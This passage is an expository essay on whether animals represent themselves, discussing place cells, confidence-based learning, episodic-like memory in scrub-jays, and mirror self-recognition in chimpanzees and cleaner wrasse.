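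This performance doesn't prove that the rat has a map. *Philosophical Dimensions of the Morris Water Maze* (Dopkins, 2023) suggests that the rat may instead be following its own scent from earlier trials, or may have learned to swim in a certain direction when it sees a certain landmark. O'Keefe reports that rats with hippocampal damage can't learn to find the hidden platform but have no trouble with a visible one. The hippocampus is therefore important for the task, but the damage removes much besides place cells.

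Recordings connect the signals more closely to behaviour. In 2025 Jing-Jie Peng, Kevin Allen and colleagues recorded grid cells in mice that had to find their way home by keeping track of their own movements. The direction implied by the cells drifted during a trip, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head home. The grid pattern also shifted within a single trip to line up with an object that mattered for the task, so the cells did not keep one fixed set of coordinates for the whole arena. The drift in these cells may have caused the mouse's errors, but an earlier signal could also have caused both.

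To test the direction signal in rats, William Butler, Jeffrey Taube and colleagues used light to inhibit a pathway from the brainstem. This made the head-direction cells unstable in the dark but did not affect how the rats moved. In a homing task, the same treatment made the rats head home in the wrong direction, and their errors fell within the range expected from the cells' instability. This is similar to the fly result, though the experimenters destabilised the compass rather than setting it to a chosen heading.

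Two experiments on mice come closer to changing a chosen place signal or the mouse's response to it. In 2015 Gaetan de Lavilléon, Karim Benchenane and colleagues stimulated a reward pathway in the brains of sleeping mice whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the mice went to the place where that cell normally fired. Nothing good had happened to them there, so the cell's activity during sleep must have represented the place. But the stimulation gave the mice a new goal without misleading them about their position.

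In a 2020 test of position signals, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at a certain point. They identified the place cells that fired there, then used light to activate a small group of them while the mice were elsewhere. The mice licked more, as though they had reached the reward point.

The simplest explanation is that the mice thought they were at the reward. But they had spent many sessions licking while those cells were active, so the cells might have come to trigger licking directly, as a bell might. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give the mice more than one use for the same position. Either way, the activity of the place cells affected what the mice did, which recordings alone could not show.

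### Does a map need a self?

Even if place cells guide a mouse to its food, it doesn't follow that the mouse thinks about itself. Campbell (1994), in *Objects and Objectivity*, argues that an animal can tell places apart by how it would have to move to reach them, without thinking about how those places relate to it. He writes that an animal that keeps track of places by keeping track of its own movements "need not be thinking ...".

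Campbell says much the same about some animals that use landmarks. He considers a model of the water maze in which the rat, while on the platform, records its distance to each cue around the pool. On its next trial, it compares its present distances with the recorded ones. It tends to swim towards cues that are farther than recorded and away from cues that are nearer. The sum of these tendencies sets its course and gets it to the platform without a map.

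O'Keefe's own model is more powerful. In it, the rat uses the layout of the surrounding cues to calculate their centre and a fixed reference direction, and stores each goal's position relative to that centre. If the food is at (3, 1) and the rat calculates its own position as (−1, 2), it subtracts its position from the food's to get (4, −1), the course to swim. With water at (0, 5), the same position gives a course of (1, 3). Every such calculation uses the rat's own position, as in Hauser's argument for a marker on the map.

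Campbell grants that this model can do more, but denies that it gives the rat an objective conception of space, because the whole map still gets its meaning from what the rat does with it. Campbell thinks a detached conception would be more like a diary, a record of what caused what at particular times, kept whether or not it affects what the writer does next. Knowing oneself as an object also requires some understanding of one's own causal history, such as that a memory is a trace of something one saw.

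O'Keefe replied that Campbell conflates two kinds of motivation. Animals explore new surroundings out of curiosity, before they need anything there. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty can build a map and use it later to find food or escape danger. O'Keefe calls the map objective in the sense that the rat's needs did not shape it.

That seems right about how maps form, but it doesn't answer Campbell's claim about what gives them their meaning. A street map can be entirely a tool for getting about, even though it may have nothing to do with any particular errand. O'Keefe also concedes that the rat's map stays tied to the animal's present location, because a corollary discharge shifts the represented position as the rat moves. He speculated that more cognitively developed animals could break this link and imagine being elsewhere. Later recordings suggest that rats' place cells can represent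 places ahead of the animal along possible routes.

The two men agree more than their exchange suggests, since neither thinks that finding a place requires a concept of oneself. O'Keefe suggests that such a concept develops when a map includes time as well as space, and he takes the self to be the representation of one's own body in that map. He knew of no evidence that rats have one.

### An insect's point of view

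In 2016, Andrew Barron and Colin Klein went further and argued from insect navigation that insects have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be an insect. In their view, such experience depends on a unified model of the animal's surroundings from its own position, which takes account of its movement and needs. They attributed this model to the midbrain in vertebrates and to a group of structures in insects that includes the fly's compass.

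Barron and Klein based their argument partly on behaviour. A hungry ant or bee can head for a place where it found food before, even when it can't sense the food from where it starts. They contrasted this with the nematode worm, which moves about more when hungry but doesn't head for any remembered place. They did not claim that insects reflect on themselves.

Critics, including Brian Key and colleagues, denied that this comparison shows that insects have experiences. Much of the argument for insect experience assumes that the vertebrate midbrain is enough for experience, but many neuroscientists think the cortex is also needed. If they are right, a similar function in an insect's brain shows only that insects and vertebrates solve a similar problem.

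The compass experiments don't help either side much. They show that a fly compares its heading with a goal and turns accordingly. A ship's autopilot does this too, and few people think an autopilot has subjective experience. Barron and Klein could answer that an autopilot doesn't combine its heading with hunger, fatigue and a view of the world. That is true of most autopilots, but then their argument depends on this integration, and the compass experiments tested a much smaller circuit.

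### Who reads the map?

Some theorists doubt that talk of maps in the brain explains even navigation. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* (2025), Guest and Martin ask who is supposed to read these maps. A street map is useful only if someone looks at it and works out a route. A theory that puts a map in the brain therefore seems to need a reader there too, and that reader would need the very abilities the theory was meant to explain. The title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for cake can't include a cake, even a small one, as an ingredient.

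Guest and Martin also think that in much research, scientists act as the reader of the signals without admitting it. They find that certain cells fire in certain places, and then use that firing to work out the rat's position. But a brick's temperature and moisture also correlate with the weather, and hardly anyone would say that the brick represents the weather. Guest and Martin argue that calling a set of place cells a map only gives a new name to something that still needs explaining.

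Their paper quotes the behaviourist Edwin Guthrie, who complained in 1935 that "the charts do not control the movements of the ship". In Ismael's example the chart helps control the ship, but only because the crew turn a position and a destination into an order. So Guthrie's objection is fair against any theory that describes an internal map but doesn't explain how position and goal are turned into movement.

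In the fly, PFL3 neurons receive a heading and a goal and steer the fly by producing a stronger signal on one side than the other. This requires no understanding of what a heading is, and no smaller navigator has to read the output, so the regress stops. The fly's ring also differs from the brick, whose warmth doesn't make anything in the wall prepare for sunshine, because activity on the ring guides behavior. When experimenters rotated that activity, the fly turned to correct the false heading.

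The objection is harder to answer for place cells. Guest and Martin cite Russell Epstein and colleagues, who hold that a useful cognitive map needs one mechanism to connect its coordinates with fixed features of the surroundings and another to plan a route. They say that scientists have yet to find either. The experiment with the licking mice showed that something in the brain responds to place cells, but not that it uses them to plan routes. Still, the hypothesis that these cells supply the animal's position explains something, because it predicted what would happen when experimenters activated them.

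Guest and Martin ask scientists who keep using the term to specify what the map computes and how. To start, researchers could train mice to find food in one corner of an arena and water in another, then activate the place cells for a spot several metres from the mouse. If the cells supply a position for planning, a hungry mouse and a thirsty one should set off in different wrong directions, each matching the direction from the false position to that mouse's goal.

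## What do simulated choices, confidence and memory of one's own past add to learning?

A rat's place cells can fire for a place where the rat isn't, without help from an experimenter. A rat still learning a maze often stops at a junction and looks one way and then the other before it moves. Psychologists in the 1930s called this *vicarious trial and error*, because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths in its head.

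In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus while rats paused like this. The activity represented places ahead of the rat, first along one arm of the maze and then along another. Hills and Butterfill, reviewing this and later recordings, report that these sweeps follow one route at a time and end with activity in brain regions that respond to reward. The sweeps are most frequent when the rat has little experience of a choice, and become rarer once it favours one path. This activity can also predict where a rat will go, including along a new route to a known goal.

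Behaviour suggests that rats look ahead too. In 1949 Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let a rat explore a T-shaped maze with food in both end boxes, one light and one dark. They then gave it electric shocks in a dark chamber outside the maze. When they put it back in the maze, it went to the light box. The rat had never been shocked in the maze, so it must have linked one turn with the dark box, and darkness with shocks.

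None of this shows that the sweeps guide the choice. In the closest experiment, from 2012, Shantanu Jadhav, Loren Frank and colleagues interrupted short bursts of hippocampal activity in awake rats. The rats had more trouble learning a task that required remembering which arm of a maze they had last visited. Those bursts often replay paths through a maze, but they are a different kind of activity from the sweeps at junctions.

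### The imaginary strawberries

Hills and Butterfill argue that an animal can't choose this way without a simple kind of self. They start with the most basic design they can think of:

1. The rat can't decide, so its brain blocks movement.
2. It picks a path at random and runs through its memories as if it were walking there.
3. It repeats this until it has enough information to choose.
4. It unblocks movement and goes.

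But this rat learns from imaginary events exactly as it learns from real ones. If it imagines eating all the strawberries at the end of the left-hand path, it will conclude that the strawberries are gone and that it is full. So the brain has to copy the rat's present state (or at least mark the simulated state as separate), run the simulation on that, and keep only some of the results. The rat should retain the information that there are strawberries on the left and discard the conclusion that it has eaten them.

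Hills and Butterfill call each simulated run a *q-self*, with "q" for "query", and the actual animal's point of view the *p-self*, or primal self. They write that telling the actual point of view from the simulated ones "just is distinguishing the self from things that are not the self". Their primal self is minimal. It lasts only as long as the simulations do, the rat needn't think of itself as having a life, and a robot could have one.

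They are right that the rat has to mark which events are real, but those marks needn't represent the rat itself. Someone who plays chess by post may try out moves on a spare board. She has to remember which board shows the real game, but neither board represents her.

The imagined rat is also the rat itself. The simulation is useful only because the rat that would reach the strawberries is the one now standing at the junction. The rat distinguishes what is happening to it from what might happen to it, rather than itself from something else.

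A very simple mark could distinguish where a rat is from where it might go. While a rat moves about, activity in its hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, and within each cycle the cells for the rat's own position tend to fire before the cells for places ahead. A brain area that responded only to the early part of each cycle would receive information about where the rat is, and one that responded only to the later part would receive information about where it might go. Nobody has shown that rats keep the two apart this way, but this timing would separate them without any element that represented the rat.

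Simulation does require more than the desert ant's running total. When experimenters activated the place cells for a reward location, mice licked as though they had arrived there. A rat at a junction activates the cells for the food's location without such stimulation, but doesn't start chewing. It therefore represents its actual position and the simulated one in the same format, and only the actual one controls its mouth. This means the rat has a self-locating state, which is on the second rung of the ladder.

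The argument for a higher form of self-representation would be stronger if the simulation included changes in the rat itself. Suppose that salty food on the left-hand path would make the rat thirsty by the next junction. To plan for that, the rat would need separate values for its own thirst now and later. Hills and Butterfill come close to this when they say that the primal self's rewards must be kept apart from simulated ones. But the sweeps show only that the rat represents places ahead, not that it represents how it will feel there.

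They also point out that people with hippocampal damage have trouble imagining the future and have a degraded sense of self. This is weak support, since damage to one brain region can impair two largely unrelated abilities.

### Practising without being told the answer

Simulation lets an animal judge an action before taking it, but the animal may also need to judge the action afterwards, when nothing shows whether it was right. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* gives the example of a radiologist looking for tumours in mammograms, who can get a definite answer only from surgery.

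In *reinforcement learning*, a learner works out what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. It keeps an estimate, *V*, of the reward it expects, and moves the estimate towards each reward it gets. When there is no reward, the learner could use its own confidence, *c*, instead:

V ← V + α(c − V)

The arrow means the value on the right replaces the old *V*, and α sets how fast the estimate moves. Suppose the learner is usually 0.5 sure of its answers, is 0.8 sure of this one, and has an α of 0.1. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53. The difference of 0.3, called the *confidence prediction error*, measures how much surer the learner is than usual.

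By itself, this rule only tracks how sure the learner tends to be. To get better at the task, the learner must also use the same error to change how it reads the evidence. Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, tested whether people do this. They briefly showed 29 women faint striped patches hidden in visual noise. The women rated how sure they were which way each patch was tilted, then gave their answer, and nobody told them whether they were right.

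They improved anyway, with the contrast they needed to see the tilt falling from 8.6 to 7.7 per cent during training. They got better only with patches tilted from the axis they had practised on (vertical for some, horizontal for others), and some of the benefit remained ten weeks later.

In the model that Guggenmos and colleagues fitted to the answers, detectors for each tilt feed into units that decide between the two tilts. After each trial, every connection changes by

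learning rate × prediction error × detector activity × decision-unit activity.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.3, a connection between a detector at 0.9 and a decision unit at 0.8 gains 0.0216, while one between a detector at 0.2 and the same unit gains 0.0048. If the learner is less sure than usual, the error is negative and the most active connections lose the most. Over the session, the model's connections between matching detectors and units grew stronger, and the mismatched ones grew weaker.

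Brain scans taken during training fit this account. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to unexpected rewards, rose and fell with the confidence prediction error. *The value of confidence* describes the same finding from several other studies. Women with a stronger signal on the left side tended to learn more (a correlation of 0.40), but the relationship was weaker on the right and not statistically significant.

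Still, the experimenters didn't manipulate anyone's confidence, so the signal might accompany learning without causing it. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* lists exposure to a stimulus as another reason why people improve without feedback. In the study that mentions the radiologist, people whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy learned more about predictive cues when they got no feedback. We'd expect this if confidence causes the learning, but these people might also just be better learners.

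Learning from one's own confidence can reinforce mistakes. Someone who is 0.8 sure of a wrong answer gets the same prediction error of 0.3 as someone who is 0.8 sure of a right one, so she strengthens the connections that produced her mistake, whereas feedback from an outside teacher would have weakened them.

### How long should a rat wait for water?

Researchers have switched off part of the rat brain that uses confidence. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) gave rats a mixture of two odours, and the rats had to go to a left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. If they chose correctly, water usually arrived after a delay of half a second to eight seconds. If they chose wrongly, nothing happened, and they had to decide when to give up. On a few correct trials, the experimenters withheld the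 water to see how long the rats would wait.

The longer a rat waits without getting water, the likelier it is that it chose the wrong port. It should leave when its chance of getting water in the next moment drops below what it could earn by starting again. Lak and colleagues show that the best waiting time is

τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/κτ ]

where *C* is the rat's confidence, τ is the typical delay (1.5 seconds), and κ is the rate at which it could earn rewards elsewhere. If κτ is 0.2, a rat that is 90 per cent sure should wait 1.5 × ln 36, or about 5.4 seconds. A rat that is 60 per cent sure should wait 1.5 × ln 6, or about 2.7 seconds.

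The rats behaved much like this. They were right about half the time when they gave up soonest, and nearly always right when they waited longest. The experimenters then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, in four rats. These rats chose between the odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average. But they waited less after right choices and longer after wrong ones, so their waiting time predicted less well whether they were right. In three other rats, the drug missed the area and had no such effect.

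The experiment used only four rats, but impatience doesn't explain the result, because impatient rats would have waited less after every choice. The experiment shows that rats use something like confidence to decide how long to wait, but not that they use it to learn, since these rats already knew the task.

### Uncertain about what?

Lak and colleagues call confidence a kind of *metacognition*, or knowledge about one's own thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has long denied that experiments like this show metacognition. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that a well-known experiment on macaques does not show it. The monkeys judge, for example, which of two lines is longer. They get food if they are right and a dull pause if they are wrong, but they can also skip the trial. They skip more often when the lines are hard to tell apart, and many psychologists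 conclude that the monkeys know they are uncertain.

Carruthers and Williams think the monkeys are just avoiding a risky guess. A monkey imagines choosing each line, expects a pause either way, and prefers to skip. It is uncertain about the lines, but it doesn't have to think about its uncertainty. Results from capuchin monkeys provide some support for this, because the capuchins skipped more when guessing was riskier. They rarely skipped when there were two answers and a guess was right half the time, but they began to skip the hard trials when there were six answers and a guess was usually wrong.

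Carruthers and Williams also describe a test they ran with colleagues, in which people's performance on a skipping task like the monkeys' had almost no correlation with how well they judged their own confidence in words. Autistic adults did as well as others on the skipping task but were worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams admit that the two tasks might use separate kinds of metacognition. Proust (2019) thinks the prefix "meta" has led people to assume that metacognition must involve thoughts about thoughts. So the two sides may differ only in their name for what the monkey does.

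The same reply applies to the rats and to the women in the scanner. A rat can wait because water is likely to come out of this port, which is a fact about the port. In the model, the women's confidence depends on the difference in activity between the two decision units, which is large when the patch is clearly tilted one way.

But the rat's confidence does partly reflect the rat itself. In the model that Lak and colleagues use, confidence depends on how far the mixture seems to be from an even split, compared with how noisy the rat's sense of smell is. Suppose a mixture seems to contain 56 per cent of the first odour. If the rat's readings typically vary by 6 percentage points, it has about an 84 per cent chance of being right. If they vary by 12 points, its chance is only 69 per cent. If a rat waits for the right length of time, its waiting must therefore be adjusted to the noise in its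 own sense of smell.

The rat need not represent its nose as its own, because it has only one and the tuning can be built in, like the ant's assumption that its vector is about the ant. People who tell each other how sure they are, by contrast, have to keep track of whose confidence is whose. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami, Chris Frith and colleagues had pairs of people judge faint patterns and discuss their answers when they disagreed. When the two had similar ability, they did better together than the better of them did alone, apparently because they told each other how sure they were.

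### Worms, peanuts and what happened last week

An estimate like *V* keeps very little of the past. After it moves from 0.5 to 0.53, the learner can't tell from it what happened or reconsider the event later. *Episodic memory*, the memory of particular events, keeps the details.

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub-jays have anything like it. These birds hide food and come back for it. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Each jay hid one of the foods in one side of a tray of sand, hid the other food in the other side 120 hours later, and searched the tray 4 hours after that. Jays that had learned that worms rot looked for the worms when they were 4 hours old, but for the peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old. A second group, whose old worms the experimenters had always replaced with fresh ones, looked for worms in both cases. The experimenters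 removed all the food before the test trials, so the birds couldn't have been following a smell.

The second group rules out the possibility that jays simply forget where old worms are. The first group must have combined memories of what they hid, where they hid it, and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this *episodic-like* memory. They left open whether jays relive the event as people do, because jays can't describe their experience.

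Many psychologists think that episodic memory exists mainly to help us imagine the future, in which case it would supply material for simulations like the rat's. The philosopher Alexandria Boyle (2019), in *Learning from the Past*, argues instead that its function is to store information about the past. An animal often can't tell during an event which details will matter. If it keeps a record of the event, it can learn something new from it long afterwards. Boyle thinks this helps with reasoning about the world, with skills and with social life.

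Jays seem to do this. In a later experiment by Clayton and her colleagues, jays hid crickets and only afterwards learned that crickets spoil sooner than they had thought. The jays then changed where they searched, which they couldn't have done if they had stored only "look here first" when they hid the food.

A jay's record of a cache may not have to include who hid the food. If a jay remembered only its own caches, "who" would always be the same and could be left out. Jays also watch other jays hide food and then steal it, but a jay may not need to know whose cache it was to find the worm. It does need to know if it treats its own caches differently, as scrub-jays do when they move their food after another bird has watched them hide it. Even then, the jay might tell the caches apart by the kind of memory it has, because a memory of pushing a worm into the sand is unlike a memory of seeing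 another bird do it.

Boyle's social cases are more demanding, because someone who wants to learn from a quarrel she remembers has to know which of the angry remarks were hers. She already knows this if she remembers making them, but with a recording she would have to recognise herself first.

Learning often happens without simulated choices, confidence or memory of one's own past. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, practised drawing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days, but each time he had no memory of having done it before. Someone can therefore learn a skill without remembering the practice, though remembering it may help them work out what went wrong.

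### Mistakes about the bus and mistakes about oneself

In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski argue that agents that learn from their mistakes must have representations, because working out what went wrong requires having been wrong about something. In their example, Alice waits at a bus stop for a bus that was cancelled the day before. Waiting there is a sensible way to get to university if the bus is coming, so a false belief explains her failure. If she later gets better at catching buses, it is because her beliefs have become more accurate.

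A device can correct itself without having beliefs or anything like them. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing a valve when the engine runs fast and opening it when the engine runs slow. Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that the governor represents the speed, because nothing in it checks whether its measurement is right. A controller could make that check by comparing two independent speed gauges. Bielecka and Miłkowski add that training a neural network also involves computing the network's errors, but that this isn't enough to make its internal states representations.

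The electric fish is hard to classify. Its negative image predicts a pulse and fades when the pulse stops coming. That looks like correcting a false prediction, but the mechanism might be no more than a very adaptable governor.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that learners represent themselves, because Alice was wrong about a bus rather than about herself. The controller with two gauges is more interesting, because when the gauges disagree it has to consider that the fault is in its own equipment and not in the engine. Alice might face the same choice. If the bus doesn't come, the timetable may have changed, in which case she should look up the new times, or she may have misremembered it, in which case she should trust her memory less.

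Confidence could help a learner choose between these explanations. If a rat was sure of its answer and got no water, it has reason to suspect that the rule has changed, whereas an unsure rat has more reason to suspect that it misjudged. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* describes a test of this in rats that judged ambiguous pictures and showed their confidence by how long they waited. When the experimenters reversed the rule, confidence helped the rats learn the new one. Inhibiting either the anterior cingulate cortex or the basolateral amygdala removed this benefit.

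This is the best evidence here that confidence contributes to learning. But Carruthers could argue that the rats only needed to remember how clear the picture had been. To rule that out, an experiment would have to keep the pictures equally clear while the rats' eyesight got worse. If the rats then began to attribute the absence of a reward to their own misjudgement, they would be using information about their eyesight rather than about the pictures.

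## Do animals represent themselves as objects, and do they use it?

A rat never has to work out whose nose it is smelling with. Recognizing its own body in a mirror is harder, because it sees other animals' bodies with the same eyes. An animal that sees a stain on a face in the mirror has to work out whose face it is, and most animals at first treat the reflection as a stranger.

### The mark test

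In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave four chimpanzees a mirror for ten days and then tested whether they recognised themselves. His procedure, the *mark test*, has four steps:

1. The animal lives with a mirror for several days.
2. The experimenter anaesthetises it and dyes one eyebrow ridge and one ear, where it can see the marks only in a mirror.
3. Once it is awake, observers count how often it touches the marks with no mirror present.
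4. They bring the mirror back and count again.

An animal passes if it touches the marks much more often with the mirror than without it. The count without the mirror shows whether the animal can feel the dye or touches its face a lot anyway. Gallup also marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They didn't inspect their marks in the first 30 minutes, which suggests that chimpanzees have to learn what a reflection is.

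Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, give these approximate pass rates:

| Species | Animals tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | 40% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Cleaner wrasse (a small reef fish) | 18 | 94% |

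Several of these samples are very small, and Gallup himself accepts only the evidence for chimpanzees and, with less confidence, orangutans. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, list gibbons, macaques, pigs, sea lions, grey parrots and octopuses among the species that failed. They also list gorillas, although a few individuals have passed.

Failing the mirror test doesn't show that an animal can't recognise itself. Gorillas mostly avoid eye contact, so they may never look at the mirror long enough to learn how it works. Chimpanzees soon lose interest in a spot of dye. Even among human infants, only about 65 per cent pass by 18 months.

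An animal could also pass the mirror test without recognizing itself. It might mistake its reflection for another animal with a mark and check whether it has one too.

### Pooh and the woozle

Gallup concluded that an animal that passes the mirror test has a concept of itself as a continuing psychological being, and can use what it knows of its own mind to understand other minds. Boyle, in *Mirror Self Recognition and Self-Identification*, thinks he goes much too far, because a mirror shows a chimpanzee its face and nothing in the task draws attention to its thoughts. But she also thinks knowing what one's body looks like is not enough to pass.

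She bases this on what monkeys can do with mirrors. Japanese macaques can learn to guide a hand they see only in a mirror, well enough to press lighted keys in the right order. They can also see much of their own bodies directly. So they seem to have what they need to conclude that they are seeing themselves in the mirror, yet these macaques kept failing tests of self-recognition.

Boyle compares an animal at its first mirror to Winnie-the-Pooh, who follows footprints round a thicket in search of a "woozle" and eventually learns that they are his own. Pooh represents himself in two ways. When he feels hungry, he represents himself without using any description. When he follows the trail, he represents himself as something in the world, the maker of the footprints. To think "that's me", he has to connect the two, and he could be wrong about who made the footprints.

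She calls the ability to make this connection *objective self-awareness*, because it means thinking of oneself as one of the objects in the world. In her view, macaques lack it, and an animal that recognises its reflection must have it. She doesn't claim that such an animal has a full concept of itself, since it might be able to think of itself this way only in front of a mirror.

The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposes a simpler explanation, *kinaesthetic-visual matching*. On his account, an animal can form a rough visual image of its body from the feeling of its posture and movement. In the mirror, it sees a shape that looks like this image and moves when the animal does. If the animal also knows that mirrors show what is in front of them, it can infer that the shape is its own body.

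Boyle replies that this leaves out the crucial step. Either the animal knows straight away that the felt image is of itself, or it has to identify the image as its own. If it knows this straight away, it can see that the thing in the mirror resembles it, but it still has to realise that the thing *is* itself. If it has to identify the image, matching already includes the objective self-awareness that Mitchell hoped to do without.

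This argument is good if the last step is a thought. But the step might instead be a connection like the one engineers made between the name "JP-B4" and the wheels of Anderson and Perlis's leaking robot. A chimpanzee's brain might connect places on the reflected body to places on its own, so that it touches its own brow when it sees a stain on the reflected one. Some macaques have passed the mark test after long training that paired what they saw with what they felt, as we'd expect if they had lacked only such a connection. Gallup and his colleague James Anderson call this a mere simulation of self-recognition. Boyle allows that training might produce real self-recognition.

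Testing what the animal can do next would help separate these readings. Connecting places on the body in the mirror with places on its own body can help an animal remove stains, but an animal that has identified itself with the reflection should also be able to use other things the mirror shows, such as its own size.

Boyle also describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed human infants' clothes before marking the infants for the mirror test. The infants did worse on the test, but those who had a chance to see their new clothes first did much better. The infants seem to have been comparing their reflection with a stored idea of how they looked, and they made mistakes when that idea was false.

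### A fish with a spot on its throat

Cleaner wrasse eat parasites off the skin of larger fish, so they have good reason to notice small brown dots. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave ten of them a mirror. Seven attacked their reflections at first. Over the next few days, the attacks gave way to odd behaviour, such as swimming upside down towards the glass, and then to long periods near the mirror without fighting.

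The experimenters injected a brown mark under the throat skin of four wrasse, where the fish could see it only in the mirror. A wrasse can't touch its throat, but it can scrape it on a rock. Three of the four did so, 37 times in all. None of the fish scraped their throats when the injected gel was transparent, or when the mark was brown but the mirror was covered.

Gallup and Anderson were not convinced and wanted more fish, repeated studies and better controls, according to a 2022 paper by Kohda and colleagues. They also suspected that the fish could feel the injection, and that this feeling and the sight of a marked fish might together cause scraping without self-recognition. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal thought it speculative to treat the upside-down swimming as a test of whether the reflection moved with the fish.

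The 2022 experiments were a reply to these critics. All 14 new fish that received the standard brown mark scraped their throats with the mirror and never without it. The controls tested simpler explanations:

- *The fish felt the mark.* Six fish received a deeper injection, about 3 millimetres down instead of less than 1. They scraped about as often without a mirror (2.5 times an hour) as with one (2.75). So a mark that fish can feel seems to make them scrape with or without a mirror, unlike the standard mark.
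- *Any visible mark would do it, combined with a slight sensation.* Blue and green marks, injected in the same way as the brown ones, produced no scraping. The fish apparently cared only about marks that looked like parasites.
- *The sight of a marked fish reminded them of their own throats.* Six marked fish spent two hours looking at another marked fish through clear glass, and none of them scraped.
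- *They had only learned to ignore a fish in one particular place.* When experimenters moved the mirror to the other end of the tank, six trained fish showed no aggression. Two rhesus macaques in an earlier study had begun threatening their reflections again after a similar move.

Five of nine fish that had never seen a mirror scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing one, although the nine scraped much less often on average than experienced fish (0.44 times an hour against 2.36). Wrasse usually fight their reflections for about three days, so it would be surprising if some recognised themselves within two hours. Kohda and colleagues admit that sceptics can use this result, but point out that Gallup watched his two inexperienced chimpanzees for only 30 minutes, so nobody knows how quickly chimpanzees might respond to a mark. To interpret the result, we would also need to know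 how unmarked fish behave in their first hours with a mirror.

### The fish's own photograph

A photograph doesn't move, so a fish can't recognise itself in one by matching movements. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023), Kohda, Bshary and colleagues tested ten wrasse with photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish saw a mirror, they attacked both kinds of photograph about equally, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they attacked the photographs of strangers about 20 times and those of themselves 1.4 times.

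The experimenters also made composite pictures. The fish attacked their own face on a stranger's body about twice, but a stranger's face on their own body 19 times, so they were telling the pictures apart by the face.

The fish might still have taken their own face for that of a familiar, harmless neighbour. Territorial fish tolerate neighbours that stay where they belong, but attack them if they disappear and come back. In a second experiment, eight fish saw pictures of themselves, a neighbour and a stranger. When the familiar pictures came back after a day's absence, the fish attacked the neighbour's picture 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times. This counts against the neighbour explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the fish may have taken their mirror image for a neighbour more familiar than any other.

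The third experiment is harder to explain that way. In it, eight fish that had never been marked saw photographs of themselves with a brown spot added to the throat. Six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when the photograph had no spot, or when the spot was on a familiar fish. These fish had no injection, so they had nothing to feel. This is the best answer yet to Gallup and Anderson's main objection, but the numbers are small. One fish did 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three fish scraped only once.

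The photographs show that wrasse don't need to match movements every time they recognise themselves, but they may need to at first. Kohda and colleagues suggest that the fish learn whose face is in the mirror by checking that it moves when they do, and then remember the face. So Mitchell's explanation could still be right about how self-recognition begins.

The remembered face seems to be a self-representation by Anderson and Perlis's definition, because it stands for the fish, and the fish acts on its own throat when it sees a parasite on that face. If this is right, Boyle's description of self-identification fits the wrasse as well as it fits the chimpanzee, unless a connection between a face and a throat is too simple to count as a thought.

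In 2019 Kohda and colleagues thought that the wrasse had passed the test but that this didn't show self-awareness. By 2023 they argued that the fish probably have *private* self-awareness, which means attending to one's own mental states. That goes beyond the evidence, because although a mental image of one's face is a mental state, a fish can use the image without attending to the fact that it has one, just as a monkey can be uncertain about two lines without thinking about its uncertainty.

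### Standing on the mat

The mark test shows whether an animal can connect a reflection with its own body, but not whether this helps the animal do anything else. Other tasks give the animal a goal that it can reach only by taking its own body into account.

In 2017 Rachel Dale and Joshua Plotnik asked 12 Asian elephants to pick up a stick and hand it over while standing on a mat. In some trials a rope tied the stick to the mat, so the elephant's weight stopped it from lifting the stick high enough to hand over. The elephants stepped off the mat in nearly nine out of ten of these trials, but in fewer than one in ten when the stick was loose. The difference rules out the possibility that elephants just tend to walk forward when they hand something over.

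But an elephant might simply shift its feet whenever something resists a pull. To test for this in dogs, Rita Lenkei, Péter Pongrácz and colleagues gave 32 of them a similar task, in which they had to give their owners an object attached to the mat they were standing on. In one control, the object was attached to the ground instead, so it still resisted a pull but getting off the mat wouldn't free it. The dogs got off sooner and more often when the object was attached to the mat, so they weren't just responding to resistance.

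The dog could do equally well without representing itself as an object, if it had learned to step off whenever pulling the object tightened the mat under it. It can feel the mat under its paws, and that feeling can only be about its own paws. So its success doesn't show that it sees itself as an obstacle, the way it might see a rock, which would be objective self-awareness in an animal that doesn't pass the mirror test. A more informative test would put a heavy box on the mat in some trials, with the dog standing beside it. If the dog moved the box when the box was in the way, and stepped off when its own body was in the way, it would be treating its body as one possible obstacle among others.

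### Will I fit?

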